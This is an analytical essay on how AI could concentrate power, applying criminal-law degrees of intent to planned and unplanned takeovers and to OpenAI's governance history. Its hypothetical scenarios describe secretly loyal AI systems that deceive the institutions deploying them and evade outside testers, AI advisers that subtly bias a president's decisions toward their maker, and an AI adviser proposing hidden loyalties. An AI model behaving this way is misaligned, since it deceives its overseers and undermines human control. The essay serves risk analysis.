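# The line between planned AI power grabs and concentration of power that nobody planned

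## Misuse, structure and the degrees of intent between them

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), power concentration means that a small group makes most of the important decisions and others can no longer check it. Rulers and executives today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to go along. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI could replace those people and remove that check. Power could become concentrated through a plot, as when an officer commanding autonomous weapons turns them on the government. It could also happen without one, if customers, investors and ministries each choose the best supplier they can find until one supplier runs most of what they depend on.

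Writers on AI risk call a planned power grab "misuse" and use a newer term, "structure", for concentration of power that nobody planned. Many situations fit neither description. A company's directors may want only to win a market but know perfectly well what winning will mean for everyone else. A minister may take one opportunity after another to gain power without ever having a plan. The most useful terms for these cases come from criminal law.

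### The last step and the slope

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* in 2019, most people in the field sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, such as faking video for political disruption or turning a drone into a mobile bomb. Accidents were harms from systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division useful but too narrow, because it focuses on the last step before the harm, when a person misused the tool or a system failed. The remedies therefore target that person or system, by restricting access, punishing the culprit or training engineers to be more careful.

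Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of a longer causal chain is the European railways in 1914, which on one prominent reading helped cause the First World War. Railway schedules interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and leaders who mostly thought they were defending themselves had little scope to wait. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates this kind of cause but doesn't establish how important it is.

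Zwetsloot and Dafoe's central question is whether the danger would fall if one agent were different. Someone who looks for misuse imagines the malicious person with other motives or without access, and someone who looks for accidents imagines a more patient or competent engineer. Both expect the change to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a structural perspective, in which they assume that in many situations changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may help more than asking what set the snow moving.

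They illustrate this assumption but do not test it, and they apply it to "many" situations, so it may not hold in a particular case. To find out, we have to ask whether the result would have come about anyway if this actor had held back. We can call this the replaceability test. If a second company stood ready to make the same sale, the first company was replaceable, and the explanation lies in whatever made the sale attractive to both. If nobody else could or would have made the sale, the explanation lies much more with the seller.

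The test concerns a result, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about a level of risk, and a person can cause the result without changing the risk. Without the skier who set off an avalanche, there might have been none that afternoon, but the slope would have been just as steep for the next skier. The answer therefore depends on how one describes the result. If the founders of a dominant company had stayed at university, that company would not dominate its market, but another company might.

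*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Dafoe, uses the counterfactual to define structural risks. They are harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This definition is tidier, but anyone who uses it to call a harm structural is claiming that no single actor could have stopped it, and should give some evidence for that claim.

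AI can change the structure of incentives around it, and existing pressures can also shape what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the first is markets that move towards monopoly if AI gives big companies increasing returns to scale. Their example of the second is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision software, but investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

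### One event, several causes

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) defines structural causes as incentives that make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that result in harm. One can look for such incentives in any risk, so structural risks are not a separate class. The paper uses the Uber crash, which was both an accident and a structural failure, to argue that asking which of the two it was is the wrong question. On this view, it also makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can ask how much the structural causes matter in a given case, or how much changing incentives would help compared with other measures.

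Misuse can have structural causes. Researchers release language models partly because publication brings them reputation, and somebody else then misuses the models to flood the internet with misinformation. Power can also concentrate without malice or incompetence, as when a monopoly grows because AI makes large firms easier to coordinate. A coup can have both a plotter and structural causes. Davidson and colleagues worry that military competition could push armed forces to deploy autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards, and that a head of state could later use those same weapons to overthrow the constitutional order. The coup would be his decision, but it would not have been possible without the arms race.

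Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls structural risks "a distinct category", but he also writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, so the category excludes rather little. Clarke and Whittlestone allow in a note that the term could be reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important, if one accepts vague boundaries. One of them later doubted even that, commenting that things go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, often a complicated mixture of all three, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" one of them. This seems the better view for concentrated power, where the mixture of causes needs to be described.

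### Harms that people see coming

The older division has a different fault, which bothered the AI researcher David Krueger more. His *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its prospects. He argues that calling such a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when the people responsible failed to take an obvious risk seriously. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in reply to one critic. Calling it misuse, on the other hand, suggests a supervillain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

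Several readers disputed what the word "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like nobody in particular was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed to the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which had the word in its title and assigned plenty of blame.

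They have a point about English usage, but it does not justify the division between accident and misuse. Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to treating the two categories as exhaustive, and Byrnes agreed with him on that. Suppose two countries fight a war with advanced AI on both sides, and the war kills everyone. The systems did what their makers wanted, so the outcome was not an accident in Byrnes's sense, but neither country need have been malicious.

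The distinction between misuse and structure has no term for harm that somebody foresaw and did not particularly want, but went ahead and caused anyway. It also has no term for harm that somebody should have foreseen. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested taking both terms from the law.

### Five degrees

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how much blame they carry. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys this ranking, mainly in English and American law. The American version is easier to quote because English judges have mostly declined to define intent for juries. It appears in the *Model Penal Code*, which lists four culpable states of mind. The American Law Institute wrote the code as a template, and many states have adapted it. The code is not itself law, but New Hampshire's criminal code, for one, lists the same four states (New Hampshire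 General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*). A fifth degree, pure accident, covers cases where none of the four applies.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a city an AI system that runs its waterworks. Two years later, nobody at the waterworks can run the pumps without the system, and the company can charge whatever it wants. Each row below has this same outcome but a different degree of intent.

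| Degree | State of mind | What happened at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious object to cause the result | It designed the system to make the city dependent, so that it could dictate terms |
| Foreseen side effect | Awareness that the result is practically certain | It wanted the sale, and knew that the city would dismiss its operators once the system worked |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An engineer warned that the operators might lose their skills; managers read the warning and dropped the manual drills to save money |
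| Negligence | No awareness of such a risk, where a reasonable person would have had it | Nobody thought about the operators, though any competent supplier would have |
| Pure accident | None of these | It kept the operators in practice, and then a freak flood destroyed the manual controls |

The second degree, which lawyers call oblique intent, matters most for concentrated power. Ashton takes the standard example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. His purpose is not to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. In murder trials in England and Wales, judges direct juries that they may infer intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated this.

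Read literally, a test of intent that requires a person to expect the result would exclude a bomber whose device works one time in ten. A 1993 Law Commission definition covers him, provided he knew that the result would follow in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in his main purpose. The same correction applies to a company in a technological race. Its directors may put their chance of building the system that outclasses all others at one in ten, and so not expect to dominate, but still know that they would dominate if they won.

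Two other legal rules carry over. The first is that a result someone seeks only as a means still counts as directly intended. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, someone who takes control of a government because he believes this will prevent a catastrophe has intended to take control, however good he thinks his motives are. The second rule is an exception for someone who causes harm to save the victim from something worse. If a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will badly injure the child, the law should not treat him as intending the injury. A company that builds an overpowering system to stop someone worse from building it first would like to claim the same exception. Whether it can depends on whether the danger is real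 and whether there are other ways to avoid it.

Intent is hard to prove at every point on the scale. Ashton quotes a trial judge who reminded the jury that they could not take off the top of a man's head and look inside, and had to judge by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. For companies and governments, that usually means emails, contracts, minutes and the order of events. Lawyers attach these states of mind to defined offences, and becoming powerful is mostly not an offence. The scale is therefore useful here for describing what people had in mind, not for finding them guilty.

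### Opportunism

Opportunism has no fixed place on the scale of intent. It means taking chances to gain power as they arise, without a prior plan to seize control.

Suppose the waterworks company sold its system in good faith. In the second year it quarrels with the city over fees, notices that the city cannot switch the system off, and gets a better contract. During a drought, it asks for a seat on the waterworks board and gets it. A year later it refuses to renew the contract unless the city drops an audit of the company's prices. People at the company intended each of these moves, but nobody there intended for a private firm to govern the city's water before the last move, and perhaps not even then.

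Purpose applies to the opportunist's individual steps but not to their outcome. Knowledge does not fit either, because the outcome was far from practically certain at the time of the sale. Recklessness comes closer, and may be correct for an opportunist who has noticed the danger to others. But a reckless person knowingly disregards a risk, and the opportunist may see his own growing influence simply as success.

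The law on conditional intent covers some of these people. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a purpose counts even if it is conditional, and the US Supreme Court rejected the defence of a carjacker who said he had threatened to kill only if the driver kept the keys. A general who has decided to take over if the chance comes therefore already has a purpose. It is harder to classify a general who has not decided what he would do.

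In the scenarios Davidson and colleagues find most plausible, a power-seeking person at first wants far less than full control. They suggest that leaders might contemplate seizing control only once a clear opportunity appears. They offer no data for this judgement and say they make no claim about how common such people are. If they are right, a person may come to intend a power grab only partway through the process. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post, the researcher Rose Hadshar writes that power concentration looks more like a gradual erosion of checks and balances early on and like a power grab late in the process. She is unsure whether it is best to intervene early or late.

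### Power, power grabs and four questions

A definition of power has to cover companies as well as armies. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. By this definition, the waterworks company has power over the city once it can make the city drop an audit that the city wanted. Their fuller definition of extreme concentration also requires that the actor's position become entrenched.

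Power concentration is a state of affairs, while a power grab is a deliberate attempt by a person or group to gain illegitimate control over an institution, a country or the world. Either can occur without the other. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. A successful coup in one country may therefore leave power in the world fairly well spread. Conversely, a group might grow wealthy enough to bypass governments without seizing one. Hadshar distinguishes planned concentration from emergent concentration, which results from many actors' ordinary choices without anyone aiming at it. She also sets a higher bar than the definition above, because she has a few people making *all* the important decisions, rather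 than most of them with nobody able to check them. The lower bar is easier to apply, and a group can be beyond challenge long before it decides everything.

A power grab is by definition "illegitimate", so a lawful merger is not one, however much the buyer wants to dominate. Legitimacy is harder to judge in cases between a merger and a coup, and 80,000 Hours describes the line between democratic backsliding and a coup by a sitting leader as "blurry and political".

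Misuse also needs to be defined broadly, as the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, whoever the user is. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the intent of its developer. Their definition suits a company deciding how to guard its product against criminals, but it would exclude a chief executive who used his own company's system to seize a government, since he would be acting with the developer's intent. Davidson and colleagues put the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt such a seizure.

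No single label will hold all of this, but four questions go a long way towards placing a case.

1. Did anyone aim at control? Control as a means to something else counts, and so does a plan that waits on a condition. For an opportunist the answer needs a date.
2. Did anyone foresee it? The strongest form of yes is knowledge that control would follow from success. Below that come a warning that people ignored and a risk that they should have noticed.
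3. Would it have happened without them? This is the replaceability test, and it needs a statement of the result: that this company dominates, or that some company does.
4. Did anyone deliberately entrench it? To entrench a position is to make it hard to contest or reverse. People can come into power through nobody's plan and then set about keeping it, and 80,000 Hours expects that those who hold power through AI probably will.

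A case can get a different answer to each of these questions. The waterworks company was not aiming at control when it made its sale in good faith. It may have foreseen very little, and if a rival was offering the same product, the city would probably have become dependent on some supplier anyway. But the company was entrenching itself on purpose when it made the city drop the audit.

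## Two takeover scenarios, one planned and one mixed

A coup is about as deliberate as a concentration of power can get, since someone has to decide to take over a government and gather the force to do it. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups rarely succeeded in mature democracies, where soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues warned of coups that would need far fewer people, possibly only one, because AI would replace the rest.

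### Which parts of a coup need a plotter

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. An AI workforce is *singularly loyal* if it openly follows the orders of one leader or a small group. A system is *secretly loyal* if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but advances somebody else's interests. "Loyal" here describes only how the system behaves. *Exclusive access* means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's for work such as strategy, weapons research and hacking. All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armed forces rely on such systems.

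One of their scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which puts frontier AI development under a single authority for national security, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the systems approach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn them into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he gives the order. Outside testers miss the secret loyalty because no other organisation has AI good enough to detect it, and the armed forces deploy the systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

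Reeves has no plan to seize power at first. Replacing the researchers gives him control of a laboratory, but wanting staff who never argue is common among managers. His intentions change when he orders the secret loyalties, which give him a hidden means of commanding the armed forces. If he has already decided to use it should the Pentagon go too far, he has a conditional purpose; otherwise, he is like the general who has yet to make up his mind. In both cases, he got the idea from an AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might consider a coup only after learning from an AI model without safeguards that seizing power would best serve his objectives.

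Singular loyalty can also arise without a plot. In another of their scenarios, the armed forces buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders, including orders that could enable a coup. The head of state may only want obedient forces, and the developers are reckless if they noticed the gap and negligent if they didn't. Even careful developers would struggle to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

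Exclusive access can come about through ordinary business. Frontier AI is increasingly expensive to develop, which pushes smaller developers out, and the first project to automate its own research could then pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate their researchers' work, which would leave fewer people inside to object or tell a journalist. The evidence on the number of developers is mixed. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups built those from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty have built those since. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls about threefold a year, which helps trailing developers catch up. Davidson and colleagues mention both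 trends but think the pressures towards fewer projects are stronger.

They also expect military competition to hurry armed forces into adopting AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi questioned this in a December 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Why automating human labour will break our political system*, telling Hadshar that military procurement is usually slow and that existing suppliers resist newcomers. Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because its leaders feared that the Nazis would get the bomb first. She is more worried than reassured by slow adoption, since a force that delays for years and then rushes will have had no practice in vetting AI. A coup could also succeed if only part of the army had adopted AI. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1981 coup in Ghana that ten soldiers carried out, and the rest of an army often stands aside once it believes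 that the plotters have won.

That leaves secret loyalty, which somebody has to create. Davidson and colleagues define it as deception that a power-seeking person instils on purpose, and contrast it with deception that emerges from training unintentionally, which is what other AI safety researchers worry about. Secretly loyal systems could also pass the loyalty on to systems they help to build. But Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that even a well-intentioned company might build in a secret loyalty, so that it could switch its systems off if a government tried to use them to seize power. That would still give the company hidden power over the state.

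A coup of this kind therefore needs someone to act at the end, and perhaps someone to plant a loyalty in an AI system earlier, but the rest can happen without a plan. Davidson and colleagues see some hope in this, because many potential usurpers may be opportunists. Denying people easy chances might then prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could remove the safeguards. It would do little to stop someone patient, however.

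### Apex AI and Project Fortress

Hadshar's fictional scenario for 80,000 Hours, which involves no coup, begins in 2029, when a US company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. The system speeds up work on its successors, which speed it up further. Within months, competitors, some of them in China, start the same process. Hadshar gives Apex's executives no motive at this point, and they need none beyond wanting to win a commercial race. With rivals so close behind, someone else would soon have made the same breakthrough.

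The US government then begins to fear that China will use its industrial base to overtake the United States. It consolidates all US AI development in Project Fortress, under a classified Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. The officials are concentrating control over AI on purpose, but their aim is to stay ahead of China. They must also know that the public will see little of a classified council's work, so the loss of scrutiny is a foreseen side effect.

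Apex uses its early lead to get three of the nine council seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. The company clearly wants influence, as government contractors generally do, but three seats do not give it control. The supply contract turns out to matter more than the seats, and Hadshar does not say whether anyone at Apex expected that.

By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and most people have lost bargaining power along with their jobs. Nobody in the story decided on any of this. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and Paradox AI a combined 60% of the compute for US AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the US, and the proposal "dies quietly". When members of the public ask their own AI advisers,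 which are mostly weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, they get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

The two companies intend the merger, and the president may give way in good faith. The council's AI systems are harder to classify as planned or unplanned. Hadshar writes that they all run on Apex architecture and are subtly furthering Apex's interests in ways that less advanced models cannot detect, but she does not say that anyone designed them to. Elsewhere in the profile, she writes that AI advisers may be biased because a company trained them to favour it, or because nobody thought carefully about how their training could skew them.

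If Apex deliberately trained the bias in, it planted a secret loyalty and deceived a president, and the merger is part of a plot. If nobody thought about the bias, Apex was negligent, and the merger is closer to an accident that it profited from. Apex might also have discovered the bias later and left it alone, which would be opportunism. Hadshar also does not say that the economic forecasts were wrong. An unbiased system might have given the same warning, and most people in the story already wanted to beat China, so the merger might have gone through anyway.

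By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives of Apex and Paradox "gradually cement their influence". Their AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, and their security protocols determine what information reaches the other members. News analysis and government briefings also pass through systems they control. They could seize the council outright but don't need to, because thousands of small recommendations keep every major decision in line with "their vision for humanity's future". The decisions would not all match that vision by luck, so by 2035 somebody almost certainly intends the result, though Hadshar leaves open when that intention began.

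It is hard to say whether this is a power grab. The executives hold their seats lawfully, and nobody uses force. If they know that their systems give the council misleading advice, the deception makes their control illegitimate, but if they believe the advice is impartial, they look more like very successful suppliers. The president could not tell from the advice itself which was the case.

An investigator might be able to tell that a system favours Apex. In 2025 Hadshar noted that the hidden objectives researchers had trained into AI models were still basic and easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment from the same year in which auditors looked for a hidden objective. A team that could only question the model missed it, while teams that could examine its training data found it. But finding that a system favours Apex would not show that anyone intended it to. To show intent,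 an investigator would need evidence such as the code history and development logs, which Davidson and colleagues want companies to open to auditors. In the story, Apex would hold all of these records.

### How the causes feed one another

The profile sorts the routes to extreme concentration into power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning anything that weakens people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests. Hadshar worries most about combinations of the three. Whoever seizes a leading company or a government can amass wealth and control information more easily. Wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier for its owner to seize power. People who don't understand what is happening are unlikely to stop a power grab or the accumulation of wealth.

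The Apex story contains most of this loop. The company's lead in technology wins it seats and a contract, the contract gives its systems some control over what the council knows, and the council, acting on what it believes, saves a merger that brings the company still more compute. Each step makes the next easier, so the sequence can run from 2029 to 2035 without anyone planning all of it at the start.

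Intent varies even within epistemic interference. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that its causes range from "systemic" to "strategic". At the systemic end, technology changes too fast for anyone to follow, and no one is trying to confuse people. In the middle, the powerful have better AI and simply understand more than everyone else. At the strategic end, they run persuasion campaigns or train models to filter the news in their favour. She doubts that epistemic interference alone would lead to extreme concentration. She also admits, in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, that she found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen in practice, so this is the least developed part of her argument.

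Because of the loop, a single label fits the story badly. Suppose that in 2036 the president orders an audit of the council's AI systems, and the executives respond by taking over the council. Most people would rightly call that a coup. But the executives could do it only because of a research race, a fear of China and a shift in the tax base, none of which they had planned. Calling the whole story a coup would leave out those causes, but a purely structural account might excuse the people who carried out the coup.

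Hadshar says that by the end of such a "long, messy process", clever ideas for protecting today's US government from coups may no longer apply, because the group seizing power could be some new organisation of humans and AI systems. Davidson puts more emphasis on power grabs than she does, although he also takes economic and epistemic causes seriously. She wants to consider both deliberate and structural causes. When pressed to choose, she finds worlds with powerful people actively seeking control more worrying, and thinks we will probably end up in one.

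She first wrote the profile about AI-enabled coups, then broadened it to extreme power concentration. She had come to care more about the other routes to it, but she also thought the word "coups" was more likely to start a political fight and make a broad coalition harder to build. A title's wording is therefore weak evidence of what its author thinks is the main cause.

### Coherent stories and likely ones

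Both scenarios are invented. Hadshar says that hers is very stylised, that its companies are made up and that events could go many other ways. A story like this can show that a series of steps is coherent and that no step requires anything absurd, but not that the series is likely. Its detail can mislead, because each added step makes the story more vivid but less probable. If the Apex story has six main steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 12%. These figures are only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. The general risk could be higher than the risk of any one story, because many different series of events could lead to the same outcome.

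Takeover stories differ in the assumptions they need. Apex needs a lead large enough to win its seats and its contract. If automated research speeds up progress only a little, or if competitors catch up quickly, the council could have several equally good suppliers. Hadshar accepts that a company could not secretly build a robot army and take over the world without a very large acceleration in AI progress. But she argues that a head of state who makes the army's AI systems personally loyal needs no such lead and could buy from several competing companies.

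Qureshi's strongest objection was that almost nobody wants extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now and would lose by it. Hadshar replied that events may move too fast for them to respond, or that they may not see what is happening, because normal lobbying and a permanent loss of power could look much the same from outside. Rich people might also give up their influence for a great deal of money. These replies show how resistance could fail, but not that it would. In the Apex story, a sitting president sees the danger and tries to act, but one set of forecasts is enough to stop the attempt. Hadshar's story is least convincing here, because a real president would have other advisers, a legislature and rival companies with strong reasons to challenge the figures.

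### The four questions

| Question | Reeves's coup | Apex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone aim at control? | Yes, at the latest when he sends in the robots, and arguably from the order for secret loyalties | Apex seeks influence from the start; its executives clearly aim at control only by 2035 |
| Did anyone foresee it? | Reeves does once he has the loyalties; the officials who gave him such broad authority should have seen the risk | Hadshar does not say; the government should have seen the risk of relying on one supplier for its advice |
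| Would it have happened without them? | Reeves would not rule, but his post would tempt the next director too | Apex would not dominate, but a rival a few months behind might |
| Did anyone deliberately entrench it? | Yes, by making each new generation of systems loyal to him | Yes by 2035; in 2032 only if someone designed the bias or knowingly kept it |

Replaceability is the hardest of these to judge. A more scrupulous director might have turned down the AI adviser's suggestion. For Apex, it depends on where the bias came from. If it came from careless training, a rival with the same contract would probably also have supplied biased advisers, and replacing Apex would have changed little. If someone at Apex designed it, a more honest supplier might have left the president free to block the merger.

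## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026: a founding aim against concentration, and growing power

An investigator in the Apex story would have to rely on the company for its records. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had to give many of its records to a court because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it. The founders said they wanted to prevent a few people from controlling AI, and in 2017 they argued in writing about which of them might end up controlling it. According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), OpenAI's for-profit business was worth almost $1 trillion by April 2026, and the company now decides who may use some of the strongest AI models in the world. OpenAI has serious rivals, so this is not power concentration in the full sense. But it is a real organisation that set out to prevent concentration and became very powerful itself.

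### 2015: someone other than Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces this exchange and most of the others relevant here. Altman was using the replaceability test to justify going ahead, on the grounds that somebody would build the technology anyway and the founders could only affect who did. Google already owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

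The founders made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it would have no obligation to produce financial returns. In a draft of the December 2015 announcement, Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", but two plans from that year each left the hardest decisions to five people. Altman's first plan, in June, was for a foundation to own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide. Musk agreed to all of it. By November the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders, which would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

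The founders also meant at least two different things by spreading AI widely. In 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, suggested telling *Wired* that many agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check, which requires others to have the technology. Two months earlier, Sutskever had told his colleagues that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that OpenAI could stop sharing the science as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". An organisation can share the benefits in this way while keeping all the control over the technology.

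From the start, the board could overrule OpenAI's managers, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court if the nonprofit strayed from its charitable purpose. Tech Policy Press explains that the attorneys general had strong power because the nonprofit directly controlled OpenAI's work.

### 2017: the founders discuss a dictatorship

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 AI training chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware could eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His list of requirements included an "overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a start-up's new chips.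 As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from everyone else, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2024).

That summer the founders, including Musk, agreed that they needed a for-profit company, and Musk had one registered in September. OpenAI (2024) later published a timeline of the negotiations, with emails, to show that he had wanted this. The founders disagreed about who would control the company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly, and he described a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would eventually have about a quarter of the influence.

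Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. Then, on 20 September, they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They pointed out that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control. They did not accuse him of lying, but they worried that he would keep control as the company approached AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to, when other structures would avoid this.

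This argument applies whatever Musk intended in 2017. A safeguard that relies on someone's good intentions fails if those intentions change, and success is likely to change them. Brockman and Sutskever also admitted they had been careless about the implications for the world, partly because they expected their own shares to be worth enough. They had doubts about Altman too. They told him they did not understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

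Musk ended the talks within minutes and refused to give more money unless the others committed to staying. The nonprofit's board remained in charge. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla. The others declined, and he left the board in February. In the September email, Brockman and Sutskever had praised Altman as a genuine counterbalance to Musk and said they were much worse in that role. After Musk left, nobody with similar influence remained to counterbalance Altman.

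### 2018 and 2019: a Charter and a capped profit

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that committed it to avoid enabling uses of AI "that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", and declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The Charter did not define "unduly" or promise that OpenAI would stay small or weak. OpenAI clearly expected to become powerful if it succeeded, since the Charter committed it to use "any influence we obtain" for everyone's benefit and said it would need substantial resources and must be at the cutting edge to be effective.

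The Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would work out the details case by case, so in practice it would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. Altman published a new set of principles in April 2026 without this promise, according to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), on the website Demystify.

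OpenAI created its profit-making arm in March 2019. It said it would need to raise many billions of dollars for compute and staff and had not been able to do so as a nonprofit. Investors and employees could now receive a return up to a cap, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and Altman became its chief executive. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

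Formally, the nonprofit gave up very little. Altman later told Musk that the arrangement let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. The Fletcher School recounts that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and more than $13 billion in total by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. But most of the staff now worked for a company in which they could own a stake and which relied on a very large investor for money.

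### November 2023: the board uses its power

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Sutskever, who had questioned Altman's motives in 2017, was one of the four who removed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. The law journal article *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* compares the episode to a film that ends with "a return to power for leadership".

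The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. Altman had more power over OpenAI than the board did under Stead and Hobbs's definition, which counts whether an actor gets its way against resistance. Davidson and colleagues value employees who can refuse to cooperate, because their refusal can stop a leader from seizing control, but at OpenAI the employees' refusal defeated the board that was supposed to check the leader. The employees may have thought the board was wrong, and it had given them little explanation, but many also stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

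No public evidence suggests that anyone designed the 2019 structure to produce this result. Giving staff a stake and taking Microsoft's money were ordinary ways to pay for research. Together, they left the board unable to use its strongest power without risking the whole organisation. Someone might have foreseen this in 2019, since the same thing happens in other companies whose staff and investors prefer the founder to the directors.

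### 2025: the nonprofit keeps control, on different terms

In late 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. According to the Fletcher School, the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI's first plan to convert would have ended the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which critics addressed to the two attorneys general, argued that the nonprofit's control over how AGI is developed was so important to the mission that giving it up would violate the duty to the public.

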